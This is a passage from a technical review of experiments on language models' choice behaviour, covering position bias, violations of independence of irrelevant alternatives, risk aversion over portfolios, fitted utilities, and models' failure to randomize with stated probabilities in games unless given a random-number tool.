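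This is a serious problem for anyone who reads choice frequencies as strength of preference. The split here was 2,200 to 1 even though the two options had the same expected return. For Qwen 3 14B, the same split between two different portfolios would correspond to a gap of about 12 percentage points in expected return. More samples would only estimate the same lopsided share more precisely, so the researcher has to counterbalance. This experiment always listed A first, so it can't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of its position.

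Buchanan and Foster argue that the bias has no economic consequence, because the user ends up with the same portfolio either way, and that models show it only when the portfolios are exactly the same. Their appendix contradicts the second point. It counts how often an open-weight model favoured the same label before and after the portfolios were swapped, which means that position decided the choice:

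- When one portfolio was better in both respects, this happened in none of 1,260 pairs.
- When the higher return came with more risk, it happened in 14 percent of pairs.
- When the fitted utility function rated the two portfolios equally, it happened in 42 percent of pairs.

Position determines the choice whenever its effect on the log odds is larger than the effect of the preference. A user choosing between a safe fund and a risky one could therefore get a different recommendation depending on which the app listed first.

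The size of the label effect also varies between menus. For Qwen 3 14B, it averaged about 1.4 in log odds on the menus used to estimate risk aversion, but the model's reflexivity score implies at least 7.7 between identical portfolios. A fixed bonus for option A would be the same size in both cases. Gemma 4, Qwen 3 8B, Ministral and Llama 3.1 70B show similar increases, though Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B do not. Most of these models seem to fall back on a default label when nothing else separates the options.

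For the open-weight models, this variation has little effect on the estimates of risk aversion, because Buchanan and Foster correct each pair separately. For the commercial models, they subtract one average label effect from every menu, so the correction will be too small on some menus and too large on others.

### Adding a worse portfolio

No model satisfied IIA exactly. Llama 3.1 8B's index of 0.920 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2 when the worse third portfolio is added to the menu. GPT-4o's index of 0.301 corresponds to a factor of 5.6, and Gemma 4's index of 0.122 to a factor of 15.

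These scores don't reliably show which model is most consistent, because the index depends on κ as well as on how much the model's valuations move. If adding an option shifts two models' valuations by the same amount, the model with the larger κ will show the larger change in odds and get the lower score. The ranking of the seven open-weight models by IIA score is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by κ, with only Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B out of place.

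Dividing the change in log odds by κ converts it to percentage points of expected return. On this scale the shift is about 4.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the best IIA score, and 1.8 for Gemma 4, which has the worst. The conversion assumes the same shift in every menu and understates the average shift when menus differ, so these figures don't establish a new ranking. They do show that Llama's high score is due in large part to its weak preferences. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's result is more impressive because it combines a large κ with an index of 0.802.

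Across Buchanan and Foster's twelve models, the scores for sensitivity to position (reflexivity) and sensitivity to the menu (IIA) have a correlation of only about 0.24. Gemini scores 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on IIA, while Gemma 2 scores 0.797 and 0.327. Buchanan and Foster nevertheless suggest that the two sensitivities are closely related, because the scores "covary strongly".

Sampling error lowers the IIA scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Suppose a model satisfied IIA exactly and was equally likely to choose either of two portfolios. With 50 answers per menu naming one or the other, the two estimates of the odds would still differ by chance, and the index would average about 0.84. Combining mirrored presentations reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Sampling error can't explain a score of 0.301, but a score of 0.8 from counted answers would be weak evidence against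 IIA.

#### Does random utility fail too?

An IIA failure is compatible with random utility, though these failures may be too large for it. Buchanan and Foster don't test regularity, but their index can be used to test it indirectly. Let p(a) and p(b) be the choice probabilities on the two-option menu, and q(a), q(b) and q(c) the probabilities after the worse portfolio c is added.

1. Regularity says that q(a) can't exceed p(a). The other two portfolios must therefore share at least 1 − p(a), which equals p(b).
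2. Portfolio b beats c on both return and risk. If the model chooses b at least as often as c, then b gets at least half of what they share, so q(b) is at least p(b)/2.
3. The odds q(a)/q(b) can therefore be at most twice p(a)/p(b). The same argument with a and b exchanged shows that the odds can't fall by more than half.

A change by a factor of two gives an index of 2/3. If a model's average index is below 2/3, then on at least some menus it either violates regularity or chooses the worst portfolio more often than a better one. The open-weight models Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 14B, Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 all have averages below 2/3. Their scores come from logits, so sampling error does not explain the low averages. No model chose the worse portfolio more often on a two-option menu, so a violation of regularity seems the likelier explanation, at least for the models furthest below 2/3.

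This argument treats the position-corrected odds as the model's choice odds, but the probabilities in any single listing order could behave differently. A direct test would average each portfolio's share over listing orders and compare the averages between the two menus.

#### Training a model to satisfy IIA

Buchanan and Foster also show that training can reduce these failures. In an early attempt to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen attitude to risk, they trained it mainly on the odds between pairs of portfolios. The two resulting models scored 0.587 and 0.355 on IIA, although their estimated risk aversion matched the target. When the training also rewarded keeping the odds the same after a worse option was added, the scores rose to 0.800 and 0.948. They changed some other training details too, so the added reward may not explain the whole increase. The early result still shows that a model can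 learn the right odds for pairs without applying them to menus of three.

They also trained three versions of the nearly risk-neutral model with κ set to 1, 2 and 4. The IIA index fell from 0.948 at κ = 1 to 0.857 at κ = 2 and 0.496 at κ = 4. The larger κ accounts for only part of the fall. If the shift in valuations had stayed the same, the last score would have been about 0.80, so the valuations must have become less stable.

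### How risk-averse the models are

All twelve estimates of β are positive, so every model gives up some expected return to avoid risk. Among the open-weight models, the estimates run from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. For example, a safe portfolio might have an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and a risky one 12 percent and 35 percent. A chooser favours the risky portfolio only if its β is below about 0.0056.

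How often a model takes the risky portfolio also depends on κ. At temperature 1, the fitted equations imply that Gemma 4 takes it about 90 percent of the time, Qwen 3 8B 73 percent, Llama 3.1 8B 46 percent and Ministral 33 percent. Llama's β is much closer to Ministral's than to Qwen's, but its κ is so small that it chooses almost at random.

The estimates can change with the prompt's wording by much more than their standard errors. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open-weight models with two other wordings, a compact list and a set of neutral sentences. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Ministral was the most risk-averse model in the main experiment, but its β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both new wordings, which would make it an average one. That drop is more than 20 times the original standard error of 0.0003. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002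 with the compact list and to 0.0058 with the neutral sentences.

Changing the menus affected κ more consistently than β. In the main experiment, an algorithm had picked pairs of portfolios that differed widely in return and risk. When Buchanan and Foster instead drew pairs at random from the same grid, the estimates of β stayed fairly close to the originals, but κ rose by 7 to 47 percent for all seven open-weight models. This is probably because the log odds grow more slowly as portfolios get further apart, whereas the fitted equation assumes they grow linearly. An estimate of κ from very different portfolios would then understate how decisively the model chooses between similar ones.

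#### Letting the models reason

Four of the smaller models also answered after writing out their reasoning. This raised κ in all four, for example from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.311 to 0.608 for Qwen 3 8B, so their answers depended more strongly on the portfolios' features. Risk aversion fell by almost half for Llama and Ministral and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen.

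Reasoning increased the position effect relative to κ in all four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, being option A was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it. For Qwen 3 8B, the effect switched from favouring A to favouring B. These are small models that reason only because they are prompted to, so the result may not carry over to models trained to reason.

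#### Recovering a known preference

Buchanan and Foster chose the fine-tuned models' risk aversion in advance, so these models provide a check on the estimator. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.004560 on new menus. They report that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors the targets are roughly 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. These differences are too small to matter for choosing a portfolio. The check shows that the method can recover a preference that has the assumed form, but not that an ordinary model's preferences have that form.

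### Utilities for five hundred outcomes

Portfolios have two features, so a researcher can write a formula for their utility. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared outcomes with nothing obvious in common, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and estimated a separate utility for each of 500 outcomes.

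They used a random-utility model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. The utility of each outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The utilities of different outcomes vary independently, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If x's mean is one unit above y's and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x 76 percent of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, the share falls to 64 percent.

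Luce's rule has no such variances, but if all the variances are equal, the two models give nearly the same shares for pairs. For example, if three outcomes are evenly spaced in utility and both models give the better of two neighbouring outcomes a 73.1 percent share, then Luce's rule predicts 88.1 percent for the best outcome against the worst, and Thurstone's model predicts 89.1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues mostly collected ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0 and asked in both listing orders, which makes 20 answers per pair. The standard error is then about 7 percentage points, which is too large to detect the difference from any single pair.

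Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs and fitted the choice model. They then chose more pairs in which the outcomes had close estimated utilities or had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the model after each round.

The fitted utilities predicted choices on held-out pairs better for larger language models. Preference cycles were also rarer in larger models, with a probability below 1 percent in the largest. But the fit was scored only on whether the utilities identified the outcome the language model chose more often in each pair. If the Thurstone model predicts a 55 percent share for an outcome and the language model chooses it 95 percent of the time, the prediction counts as correct. High accuracy is therefore evidence of a consistent ranking, but much weaker evidence that the Thurstone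 model predicts the choice probabilities correctly.

The experiment offers only pairs, so it can't test IIA or regularity. Even if the Thurstone model fit a language model's pairwise choices perfectly, the language model could still change its odds of choosing one outcome over another when a third appears, as the models in the portfolio experiment did.

#### When "always A" means no preference

Mazeika and colleagues also found that some models kept giving the same letter when the outcomes swapped places. They interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when the prompt forces a choice. For example, GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. Its default letter decided the answer only when the two options were worth about the same.

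They support this reading with a comparison across many models. Averaging over both orders turns a model's "always A" answers into a 50/50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict held-out choices much better. This doesn't prove that a model uses the letter to signal indifference, because an ordinary position effect would also decide only close choices. The portfolio results also give the idea some support, since in most of the open-weight models the label effect between identical portfolios was far larger than a fixed bonus could explain.

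### Stable rankings and unstable shares

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities at different temperatures to check whether temperature affects their results. The fitted means correlated above 0.99 across temperatures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the only models they tested this way. The number of answers per prompt made more difference than the temperature, at least for GPT-4o.

This is good evidence that the ranking of outcomes stays the same when the temperature changes, but not that the choice probabilities do, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 under Luce's rule at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, a one-token answer behaves as if the utilities were 4, 2 and 0. The two sets of utilities have a correlation of exactly 1, but the probability of choosing the top outcome over the middle one rises from 73 to 88 percent.

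In Thurstone's model, choice probabilities depend on the variances as well as the means. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the probabilities unchanged, but doubling only the means makes every choice more decisive. Comparing only the means at two temperatures therefore leaves out information needed to predict choice frequencies.

Some comparisons between quantities also don't depend on the scale of the utilities, such as the rate at which a model would trade lives in one country for lives in another. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of different numbers of lives saved in each country, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This rate is sensitive to errors in the fitted curves, because they modelled utility as rising with the logarithm of the number of lives. If the curves for two countries both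 have a slope of 0.5 and differ in height by 1.15, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. An error of 0.2 in the height difference would make it 15 to 1 or about 7 to 1.

#### Paying for a hotel room

A study of hotel choices shows that a logit model can fit well without measuring choice probabilities. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between two hotel rooms for a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, club access, minibar, guest smartphone and cancellation terms. Each model answered all 240 pairs once in each listing order, at temperature zero.

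In a logit fitted to the answers, the effect of a feature divided by the effect of price gives the language model's implied willingness to pay for that feature. For access to the hotel club, the estimates were HK$1,874 a night for Llama 3.3 70B, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hotel guests in a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues valued it at HK$437.

With one greedy answer per prompt, the logit's random term stands for differences between pairs of rooms that the listed features don't capture, as Reusens and colleagues explain. It can't describe variation between repeated answers. A fitted probability of 0.7 for a room means roughly that the model would choose the better-scoring room in 70 percent of different pairs with a similar gap in scores. The model would give the same answer almost every time if asked about that one pair 100 times at temperature zero.

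They then ran the experiment ten times at temperature 0.7. The amounts the models would pay were broadly similar to those at temperature zero, with the widest spread for Llama and the narrowest for Gemini. If temperature mostly rescales the coefficients, the change cancels out of these amounts, as it does out of β. Like the correlations in *Utility Engineering*, this result is compatible with large changes in how often a model picks a given room.

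The wording of the prompt mattered more. Shortening the club's description roughly halved the club's value for all three models. A longer and more flattering description of the harbour view almost doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Changing the order in which the rooms were listed lowered the view's value for Llama from HK$511 to HK$193 and raised it for GPT-4o from HK$116 to HK$365.

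The results cover only models for which the method worked. Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models, and report problems that included choosing the first room regardless of what it offered and seeming to prefer higher prices. Buchanan and Foster could estimate risk aversion for one of the four, Llama 3.1 8B. Greedy answers show only which option is most probable, so a strong position effect can hide a weak preference that logits from both listing orders can still reveal.

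#### Ranking models by their values

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) compares models with one another instead of ranking the options for each model. Its benchmark describes situations with two defensible courses of action that represent opposite cultural values, and a model's score is the share of its answers on one side. The study covers twenty models, eleven of them also tested in Russian and at a second temperature.

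They measured stability with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every condition and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The ranking remained stable across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even where the scores changed by more than 20 percent of the scale.

Models can keep the same ranking across conditions even when their choice shares change substantially. Suppose three models choose the counted side 30, 45 and 60 percent of the time under one condition, and 50, 65 and 80 percent under another. The ranking is identical, so W is 1, but every share has risen by 20 points and the middle model now usually chooses the opposite side. A company can rely on the ranking to learn which model leans furthest in some direction, but to learn what its own model will do, it has to measure that model with the prompt and settings it will use.

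Didenko and colleagues also review evidence on how to allocate a fixed number of answers. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 judged the quality of other models' answers. Its judgments agreed with those of human judges 62.5 percent of the time when it was sampled three times in each of two listing orders, compared with 60.9 percent when it was sampled six times in one order. In an analysis by Žatuchin, increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. These results fit the earlier calculation, in which extra answers to the same prompts barely reduced the error.

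#### From forced choices to free text

Consistent answers to A-or-B questions may not predict what a model does in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but many answers still differed from the one the utilities predicted.

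Didenko and colleagues report a more discouraging result from STONIC, a benchmark that compares models' answers to a values questionnaire with their written responses to situations. The median within-model correlation between the two was 0.04. The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A utility fitted to forced choices may still be a poor predictor of what the same model writes when it isn't given options to choose from.

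The four studies also record different kinds of data:

| Study | Data recorded | Model fitted | Options per menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | Logits for open-weight models, mostly sampled answers for commercial ones | Logit | Two, or three in the IIA test |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Usually ten sampled answers per prompt | Thurstone | Two |
| Reusens and colleagues | One greedy answer per prompt, plus ten runs at temperature 0.7 | Logit | Two |
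| Didenko and colleagues | Answers, at two temperatures for eleven models | None (shares and rankings of models) | Two |

### Do the results fit satisficing?

None of these four studies fits a random satisficing model, but some of their results are relevant to it. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders, choosing whichever was listed first. If it were a satisficer that searched in listing order, both options must have passed its threshold. $10,000 would then pass too, and GPT-4o should have taken the car whenever the car was listed before the $10,000. Instead, it took the money in both orders. A fixed threshold can't explain this, but one that rises when the menu includes a very good option could.

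The portfolio data support the same conclusion on a larger scale. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the seven open-weight models favoured it in both listing orders in all 1,260 pairs. A satisficer with a fixed threshold could do this only if the worse portfolio never met the threshold. But position decided 14 percent of the choices that traded return against risk, which a satisficer of this kind would allow only when both portfolios met the threshold. It would be a strange coincidence if both portfolios met it that often in the trade-off pairs while the worse portfolio never met it in the other pairs.

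Luce's rule with a position effect explains both patterns more simply, because position decides close choices but a large difference in value outweighs it. The IIA results show that this account is incomplete, since adding a third option to the menu also changes the weights. As before, this evidence counts only against satisficing in listing order.

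## Experiments on whether language models can randomize

A player who picks between actions at random, with deliberately chosen probabilities, is using a mixed strategy. Tax authorities do this when they audit returns at random, because people would find ways around a predictable rule. A language model's repeated answers already vary, but to play a mixed strategy, the model would also have to choose suitable probabilities and then answer according to them. Foster tested these two steps separately, using a game and a task that states the probabilities.

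### A game that calls for mixing

The game, asymmetric matching pennies, comes from a 2001 article by Goeree and Holt. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row does better when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they differ. The table gives their earnings for a base prize of $100, with Row's first. The multiplier k, which Foster set to 2, 4 or 8, affects only one of Row's prizes.

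| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $100 × k, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns an average of 100kq + 100(1 − q) dollars by playing Top and 100q + 200(1 − q) dollars by playing Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/k. If q were higher, Row would always play Top, and Column would then do better by always playing Right. By the same reasoning about Column's earnings, Row must play Top half the time.

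Row's equilibrium probability of Top is therefore 1/2 whatever k is, while Column's probability of Left falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 as k rises. It is counterintuitive that a bigger prize for Top doesn't make Row more likely to play it, and people don't behave this way. When Goeree and Holt used prizes in the same proportions as k = 8, 96 percent of their subjects chose Top.

Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). All six played both roles with reasoning on, and the open-weight models also played with it off. Foster used the 12 prompt versions and the sample sizes described earlier, and repeated every game with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. This gives 1,440 replies per open-weight model and 360 per commercial model for each role and value of k. The prompt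 describes a one-time decision against "another participant" and does not mention randomizing.

### Models work out the mix, then pick one action

With reasoning on, the models played Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of their Row decisions at k = 8, much like the human subjects. Many prompts produced no variation. For 65 of the 72 versions of the Row prompt at k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies.

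Always choosing Top isn't necessarily a mistake. At k = 8 it earns more than Bottom whenever Column plays Left more than one time in eight, and a stranger in a one-off game has no way to know that Row is predictable. The habit lowers Row's payoff if opponents can learn it, which is plausible when many people use the same model. To measure how much an opponent could gain, Foster used half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best action and the other half to see what that action earned. The opponent earned 16 to 56 percent more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model.

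Gemma 4 and Haiku seemed to come closer to mixing when they played as Column. At k = 8, where the equilibrium share of Left is 12.5 percent, Gemma 4 chose Left 14.7 percent of the time and Haiku 16.7 percent. At k = 4, the equilibrium share is 25 percent, but their shares were only 16.2 and 19.4 percent, so they barely responded to the change in k.

Foster read 30 of these Column replies, half choosing Left and half choosing Right. Nearly all worked out the equilibrium mix correctly and then argued for a single action. The replies that chose Right cited its larger weight in the equilibrium, and those that chose Left broke the tie using the players' joint earnings. One Gemma 4 reply in the Row role noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". The 14.7 percent is therefore better read as how often the model settled on one argument over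 the other than as a probability that it chose.

At the $100 prize and k = 4, 42 percent of Gemini's Row replies or reasoning summaries mentioned Goeree or Holt. Gemini had evidently learned about the original experiment, so its choices may partly reflect the published results.

### Shares that only look like mixing

At k = 2, the models almost always chose the first-listed action instead of mixing. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its Row replies, and the other models did so in at least 96 percent of theirs. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so every model's pooled share was still within about two points of one half, the equilibrium value. Any model would get 50 percent here, because exchanging both players' actions leaves the k = 2 game unchanged. The 12 versions therefore form pairs of prompts that are identical except that the action names are swapped.

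Listing order can have the same effect in the other games. Nemotron, playing Column with reasoning on, chose Left about 47 percent of the time at both k = 4 and k = 8. It chose the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its Column replies.

Raising the temperature doesn't produce a mixed strategy either. Foster varied it from 0.25 to the highest usable setting for the open-weight models with reasoning off. Over that range, the average share of the less common action within a prompt version rose from 9 to 31 percent for Qwen3.8, from 18 to 36 percent for Nemotron, and from 1.5 to 7 percent for Gemma 4.

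The softmax formula predicts this drift towards one half whatever the game. In the Row role, the drift can look like progress because the equilibrium is also one half. When Gemma 4 played Column at k = 8, the higher temperature raised its share of Left from 28.1 to 31.7 percent, further from the equilibrium of 12.5 percent.

### Following stated probabilities

In the other task, Foster prompted the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise, using nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent. This task has no opponent and no prizes.

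When the two letters had unequal probabilities, a model that followed the instruction exactly would have chosen the less likely letter in about 17 percent of replies. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 never chose it in 3,840 replies each, and Nemotron chose it 46 times. Haiku and Gemini never chose it in 960 replies each, and Luna chose it 6 times. Averaged over the nine probabilities, the models' shares differed from the instructed ones by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split evenly at 50 percent, would be off by 15.4 points.

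Reasoning made Qwen3.8 worse at the task. Its error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned.

Earlier experiments had found similar results. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked several models to flip a fair coin. At temperature 1, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma always answered heads, and GPT-4 did so 89 percent of the time. People asked to imagine coin flips have the same bias but less strongly, choosing heads on the first flip about 80 percent of the time.

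In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told eight models to answer 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise, and sent 100 separate requests for each probability. When the stated probability was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1 only 2 percent of the time. All eight models switched abruptly from one answer to the other as the stated probability passed 50 percent. Even a strong preference for one answer did not prevent this switch. At even odds, Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" 98 percent of the time, but when the prompt gave "sun" a probability of 49 percent, Gemini never chose it.

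Yang and Zhang also gave models a practical problem in which they had to infer the probability. A fragment of genetic sequence matches genes A and B equally well. So far, 1,000 other fragments have matched only A and 1,500 have matched only B. The final totals should reflect the true proportions. Assigning every ambiguous fragment to B would inflate B's total, so each one should go to A with probability 40 percent. All five models tested on this problem calculated the 40 percent correctly but almost never chose A.

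### Why the requested probabilities don't appear

To choose A over B with probability 2/3 in a one-token answer at temperature 1, a model must give A a logit ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than B's. The required gap depends on the temperature, which the model usually isn't given. At temperature 0.5, the same gap would produce A 80 percent of the time.

The gaps between the top two logits are far too large for temperature to be the main problem. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o targets such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and sent each prompt 200 times. It answered A every time. Its answer changed to B when they swapped the percentages, so the instruction did affect its answer. A 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85 at temperature 1, but the gaps across their targets ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. With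 a gap of 14, the temperature would have to be about 17 for that split, and OpenAI's interface allowed at most 2.

GPT-4o could nevertheless describe the distributions well. Jang and colleagues measured error as total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move between options to make two distributions match. On five target distributions, the average error was 0.52 when GPT-4o produced one answer per request and 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities.

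Training to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared three open-weight models with the versions that existed before this training:

| Model family | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In a fourth family, OLMo 2, the error rose at each of three training stages, from 0.24 to 0.44. This fits the earlier argument that training on rewards can concentrate probability on one answer. But rewards can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's developers describe its training as imitation of example answers, without reward training from human feedback.

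Different training can reduce the error. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained a small version of Qwen2.5 by sampling a group of replies to each prompt and giving each reply the reward

2 × (q − p)

where q is the target probability of that reply's outcome and p is the outcome's share among the other replies in the group. If the target for heads is 0.3 and half of the other replies are heads, a reply of heads gets a reward of −0.4. The reward is positive for outcomes that are too rare.

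For a coin with a stated 0.5 percent chance of heads, the model originally gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent, and 4.1 percent after training. On kinds of distribution absent from its training, it still had a median error of 0.38 beyond what chance would produce. So softmax sampling doesn't prevent a model from following stated probabilities, but current models don't reliably learn to do it.

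A reasoning model could also use the randomness in its own trace. For example, it could write ten digits and keep the last digit of their sum. Even if each of the ten digits is a 7 half the time, every possible result has a probability within 0.03 percentage points of 10%, as long as the ten digits are independent.

In practice, models tend to make up the result of a single draw, and that result is predictable. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent of requests. When Jang and colleagues guided it through a sampling procedure, its error on the five targets fell only from 0.52 to 0.48. Foster's keyword search suggests that Gemma 4 described the result of a made-up draw in about 65 percent of its reasoning traces, but it never answered with the less likely letter.

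### When a model can see its earlier choices

Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of its previous choices in the prompt. At a stated probability of 50 percent, this brought the overall shares of five of the six models to between 49 and 55 percent. These models balanced their choices by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, so anyone who saw one choice could usually predict the next. The sixth, Nemotron, switched less than half the time, and its share stayed at 65 percent.

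Some of the sequences also matched the stated probabilities more closely than independent draws usually would. At equal probabilities, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. At a stated probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose the less likely letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, where about 12 would again be expected. Nemotron and the commercial models hardly ever chose the less likely letter at unequal probabilities, even with the record in view.

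Models make similar corrections within a single reply. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers, each with a 49 percent chance of being 1, the first was almost always 0 and the second almost always 1. When they asked for ten answers, each with a 15 percent chance of being 1, most models' replies clustered heavily on exactly one 1. If the draws were independent, 35 percent of replies would contain exactly one 1, and 18 percent would contain three or more.

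Van Koevering and Kleinberg found the same tendency in sequences of 20 coin flips. In stretches of eight flips, most models switched between heads and tails about five times on average, compared with 3.5 for a fair coin. People also switch too often, but usually less than the models do. Llama 3 switched after 65 percent of flips when it put spaces between the letters, but after only 38 percent when it ran them together.

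This helps reconcile conflicting reports about how well models can sample. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when each sample came from a separate request, but they passed some when the samples shared a context. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) calls sample generation a "surprising strength" because the samples sometimes matched the target more closely than a true random sampler's would. Samples that consistently match their target too closely aren't independent draws. They may be adequate for a balanced list of examples, but not for playing against an opponent who sees the earlier moves.

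### Giving the models a random-number tool

In another set of runs, Foster offered each model a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The models could request up to four numbers per decision, and they decided whether and how to use them.

On the task with stated probabilities, this nearly eliminated the problem. All six models requested a number in at least 99.5 percent of decisions. They almost always applied a correct rule, usually choosing the named letter if the number was below its stated probability. The average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what perfect compliance would produce with these sample sizes.

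In the game, the models had to decide for themselves whether to randomize. The table shows the results at k = 8, in percent.

| Model | Decisions with a draw | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Left, no tool | Left, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 10.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 93 | 96.9 | 52.8 | 46.9 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85 | 97.5 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 15.6 |
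| Qwen3.8 27B | 56 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38 | 98.9 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Equilibrium | | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Haiku came close to equilibrium in both roles, and Luna came fairly close. Nemotron requested numbers almost as often but chose Left far too much, so it randomized with the wrong probabilities. Gemma 4 requested a number in 98 percent of its decisions at k = 2, where neither action looks better, and in hardly any at k = 8. It seems to use randomness to break ties, whereas equilibrium play requires Row to keep mixing even when Top has the large prize. An opponent who had studied the models' choices could still gain about 4 to 14 percent against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was not distinguishable from zero.

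Haiku's behaviour is the best evidence here of deliberate mixing, since it called the random-number tool in 2,139 of 2,160 game decisions and then acted on the result. But the paragraph that offers the tool may itself suggest randomizing. None of Foster's games has an action that is best whatever the opponent does. Adding a game with such an action would show whether Haiku randomizes because mixing is useful or because the tool is available.

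### People who pay for a coin flip

People sometimes choose to randomize even when they have no opponent. On some questions in the repeated-choice experiment described earlier, Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects pay a small fee to have a simulated coin flip choose between two lotteries. Foster reports that 29 percent of subjects paid for it at least once. Paying for a coin flip is hard to explain as a slip, unlike changing an answer. In a study by Dwenger and colleagues that offered a free coin flip, 53 percent of subjects used it.

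Other results suggest that people's changing answers are partly deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva found that how much subjects varied their answers when repetitions were widely spaced was strongly correlated with how much they varied them when repetitions came in a row and they knew about them. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the varying choices and found that neither the difficulty of the questions nor cognitive load could explain them. Randomizing was instead related to conflicts between the lotteries' most noticeable features, such as the chances of extreme outcomes.

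Foster's tool is only loosely comparable to the coin flip, because the model gives up nothing by using it and randomizing has a strategic purpose in the game. A closer test would offer a model two portfolios and a coin flip between them that costs a little expected return. If the model often chose the coin flip when the portfolios were hard to compare, and rarely when one was clearly better, sampling noise would be a poor explanation of this pattern.

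### What failed requests say about ordinary choices

A model that could control its own choice probabilities should be able to choose option A a third of the time when asked. Most of the models tested can't do this without a tool. So if a model chooses one portfolio in 60% of samples and another in 40%, it probably isn't controlling that split.

One weakness of this inference is that a stated probability can also act as a reason to pick an option. A model trained to give the single best answer may treat "choose A with probability 51 percent" as a slight reason to prefer A, and so choose A every time. An ordinary menu contains no such cue, so the abrupt switch at 50 percent need not occur there. Arabi and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the failure comes from how developers train models and could change with the next generation.

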